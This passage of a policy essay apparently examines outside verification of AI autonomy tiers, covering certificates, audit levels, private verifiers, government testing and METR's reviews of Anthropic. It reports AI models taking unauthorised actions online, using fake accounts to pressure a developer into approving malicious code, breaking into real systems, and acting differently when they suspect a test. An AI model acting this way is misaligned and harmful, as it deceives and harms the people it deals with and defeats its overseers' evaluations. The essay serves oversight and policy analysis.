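Financial regulators wrote private agencies' credit ratings into rules on what banks and investment funds could hold, which made a high rating worth more to issuers. In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove such references. A law that exempted low-tier AI agents from liability, using tiers that someone else defined, would make a low tier more valuable in the same way.

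A check without consequences has the opposite weakness, because a company may release a model even after an evaluator finds that it belongs in a higher tier. People disagree about how much power a government should have to stop the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress for seeming to set "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

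### Four proposals for AI

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuing body would run its own private evaluations, then either grant the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that this body could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a commercial firm.

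Suppose the vendor of the shop's coding agent wants a certificate for level 4, where a human approves consequential actions. The vendor could show that the deployment function rejects every request without a recorded approval. But if customers can turn that rule off, the agent can operate at level 5, and an honest certifier would have to note this on the certificate or exclude that setting from it. Buyers would then learn about the setting before buying the agent.

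A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues allow faster renewal for minor updates, and the issuing body would decide what counts as minor. Their examples of significant changes include adding a tool that can edit a database.

*Audit assurance levels* rate the audit rather than the agent. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four of them in January 2026 in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels would help a buyer compare two products labeled "independently audited", since one auditor may have read a report by the vendor while the other spent months with the vendor's logs and staff. They don't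 define how autonomous an agent is, so they would have to be used alongside a scale that does.

*Licensed private verifiers* would compete for vendors' business under government supervision. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued for such "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and private regulators work out how to meet them. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would in its early form have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm those models caused. Each organisation would have proposed its own plan for assessing risk, so the verifiers would have written many of the rules as well as applied them. The bill did not become law that year.

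*Government testing* is the most developed of the four. The UK AI Security Institute and America's CAISI test models that companies share with them, often before release. They can work with secrets that a company might not show a private evaluator, and they don't depend on the company for funding.

They can also publish bad news. On 4 August 2026, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. This matters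 for any tier that relies on human approval, because an agent that waits for a "yes" meets the definition even if it has manipulated the person who gives it.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Access needed | What anyone has tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificates | Feng and colleagues don't say | A working agent, its specifications and the developer's evidence | Apparently nothing beyond the proposal |
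| Audit assurance levels | Probably the audited company, as in financial auditing | From limited access to continuous inspection | Outside evaluations that roughly match the lowest level |
| Licensed private verifiers | Probably the developer seeking certification | Whatever the verifier's approved plan requires | Bills such as SB 813 |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Repeated tests, mostly by agreement with the companies |

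### METR's October review

METR's work with Anthropic shows how outside review works when the company has written the tier. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company raised its own rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). On 20 October, METR published a review of the argument for that rating.

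Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

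METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The same rating could therefore be wrong for a more capable model.

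Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still can't examine those examples, but without a reviewer it would have had no way to tell that they made Anthropic look worse.

METR has found smaller errors too. When it reviewed the February report's section on automated research, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had since shown that the model couldn't do research and development on its own in key fields.

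An outside review can also be useful before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing for an outside review, though it might have found it anyway.

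### Access and independence

The terms of METR's work have varied. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and had ten business days of access. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

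In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. It also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But Anthropic kept some control over the evidence in the November assessment of how fast its research was accelerating, where it could redact any non-public information. According to Brinsa, it could also refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

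Amodei has compared evaluators like these to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. An accountant might have to give up an audit over ties to a client like the ones METR discloses. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

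The ties deserve attention, but METR's published reviews have been fairly harsh, and an evaluator protecting Anthropic probably wouldn't have called the company's evidence inadequate. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can presumably end an arrangement it entered voluntarily. METR can embarrass the company but can't order it to change a tier or delay a model.

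One company can also grant access that its rivals refuse. METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies had redacted information important to the report's conclusions. A common assessment makes companies easier to compare, as long as the least careful ones agree to take part.

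In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that verification can accomplish much yet. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra would prefer more of the evidence to be public, so that people can develop standards instead of relying on private judgements.

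This objection applies much more to the claim that "the risk is low" than to most autonomy tiers. An auditor can test the claim that the shop's agent can't deploy without a recorded approval, because a single deployment without one would disprove it. METR had to judge a long argument about what models might do in situations that nobody had observed.

### City Streets and GPT-5.3-Codex with outsiders in charge

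Suppose that an outsider had held one power in each dispute and everything else had stayed the same.

| Power held by an outsider | Tesla's City Streets | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the scale | No change, because SAE already wrote it | OpenAI could not have decided what the rule meant |
| Assigning the tier | An official level, possibly still Level 2 | Probably a finding that long-range autonomy could not be ruled out |
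| Checking the assignment | Better evidence of what Tesla intended | An objection before the release, but no power to stop it |

Tesla's case shows that an outside author can achieve little alone. SAE was independent of Tesla, but J3016 based the level on design intent and let the manufacturer assign it. Koopman's later definition of Level 2+, by contrast, would have covered City Streets because it could turn at intersections, regardless of Tesla's intent. If California had regulated that category, Tesla would have had to meet the state's requirements from the first release.

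A third party using SAE's actual definition would have had to classify Tesla's software as either Level 2, as a finished driver-assistance feature, or Level 4, as an early version of a self-driving system. Tesla, its customers and the California DMV would then have known which rules applied. A Level 4 classification would also have stopped ordinary customers from testing the software without a permit.

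An outside checker with access to Tesla's plans would have had better evidence than the DMV got from its half-hour call. But the checker might well have confirmed the Level 2 classification, and customers would still have bought a product called "Full Self-Driving".

For GPT-5.3-Codex, an outside author would have made the biggest difference to the dispute over the rule's wording. An independent body might also have written an unclear rule, but OpenAI would have had to ask it for an interpretation instead of announcing on release day that the more lenient reading was the intended one. The body might have chosen that reading too, and OpenAI would then have released the model just as it did, but with a much better defence.

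The outcome for the model depended more on who judged its long-range autonomy. If a third party had assigned the tier and been as cautious about autonomy as OpenAI was about cybersecurity, its decision would have triggered the misalignment safeguards under either reading of the rule. OpenAI might then have had to delay the release to strengthen its monitoring.

A checker would mainly have changed when the missing safeguards were questioned. It would probably have noticed the omission by comparing the planned release with the framework, and asked OpenAI to explain before the release. OpenAI could then have clarified the rule, added the safeguards or gone ahead over the checker's objection. The public might have learned of the disagreement earlier if the checker had the right to publish it.

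### Delay and frozen definitions

Outside checks take time. Anthropic published its August Risk Report, which covered the period up to July, on the 14th. METR's review of the misalignment section appeared nearly ten weeks later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. METR's review of the section on automated research took another two weeks. These reviews could still correct the public record, but they came too late to affect decisions about the models they covered.

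Agents can change even faster than models, because a vendor can add a tool in an afternoon. Requiring a new certificate for every change would make updates slow and expensive, and might delay security fixes. If the body approved most updates without close review, the certificate could soon be out of date. A narrow certificate would reduce the problem. A vendor that certified only its approval mechanism could change the rest of the agent freely, as long as no other part could deploy code.

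An outside author may also be slow to correct mistakes. Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication after about a year, but if a legislature had copied the original into law, developers might still be following it. However, a company can't quietly relax a definition it doesn't control. A standards body could keep the wording stable and publish dated interpretations as new cases arose, which would have helped in the Codex dispute.

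### Secrets and lenient assessors

Thorough checks require access to information that companies have good reasons to protect. Details of training methods could help competitors, and a description of how a company monitors its agents could help someone evade the monitoring. An assessor who has seen several companies' systems is also an attractive target for spies. Confidential access reduces some of these risks, but the public then has to trust the assessor's account, as readers of METR's redacted assessment had to.

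Publishing the reasons for redactions helps readers see how much of a conclusion depends on hidden evidence, though they still can't check the conclusion itself. METR, for example, had the right to say whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the hidden information was important to METR's findings. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

If vendors can choose their assessors, they may pick the most lenient. The risk would be especially high with licensed private verifiers, because the vendors would be their customers. A government could revoke a careless verifier's licence, but it would first have to discover the carelessness.

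An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator, which randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. These auditors reported more truthfully and the factories they audited reduced their pollution, according to results published in 2013.

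A similar fund could pay for assessments of AI agents, with vendors contributing but not choosing who assessed them. It would work best where many assessors could do the job, because random assignment makes little difference when only two or three are qualified. An ordinary software engineer with access to the code could inspect the shop's approval mechanism, but few organisations can judge whether an unreleased model might sabotage research.

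### Dependence on the vendor

Even a well-paid, independent assessor needs the vendor's data. The FAA depended on Boeing's descriptions, and METR depended on Anthropic's benchmark scores and records. Testing the product directly reduces this dependence, but the tests can be too easy. Claude Mythos 5 did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR (2026) couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. An assessor in that position can confirm that a model has reached a tier but can't show that it is below the next one.

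Models may also recognise when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that the UK institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes such behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing. If an agent asks for approval only when it suspects a test, an outside assessor could give it the wrong tier as easily as the vendor could.

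Records from real use would help, since ordinary work gives an agent fewer signs that it is being tested. The vendor and its customers hold those records, and Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed a serious incident. An assessor would therefore need the right to choose which records to examine and enough knowledge of the vendor's systems to notice when some were missing.
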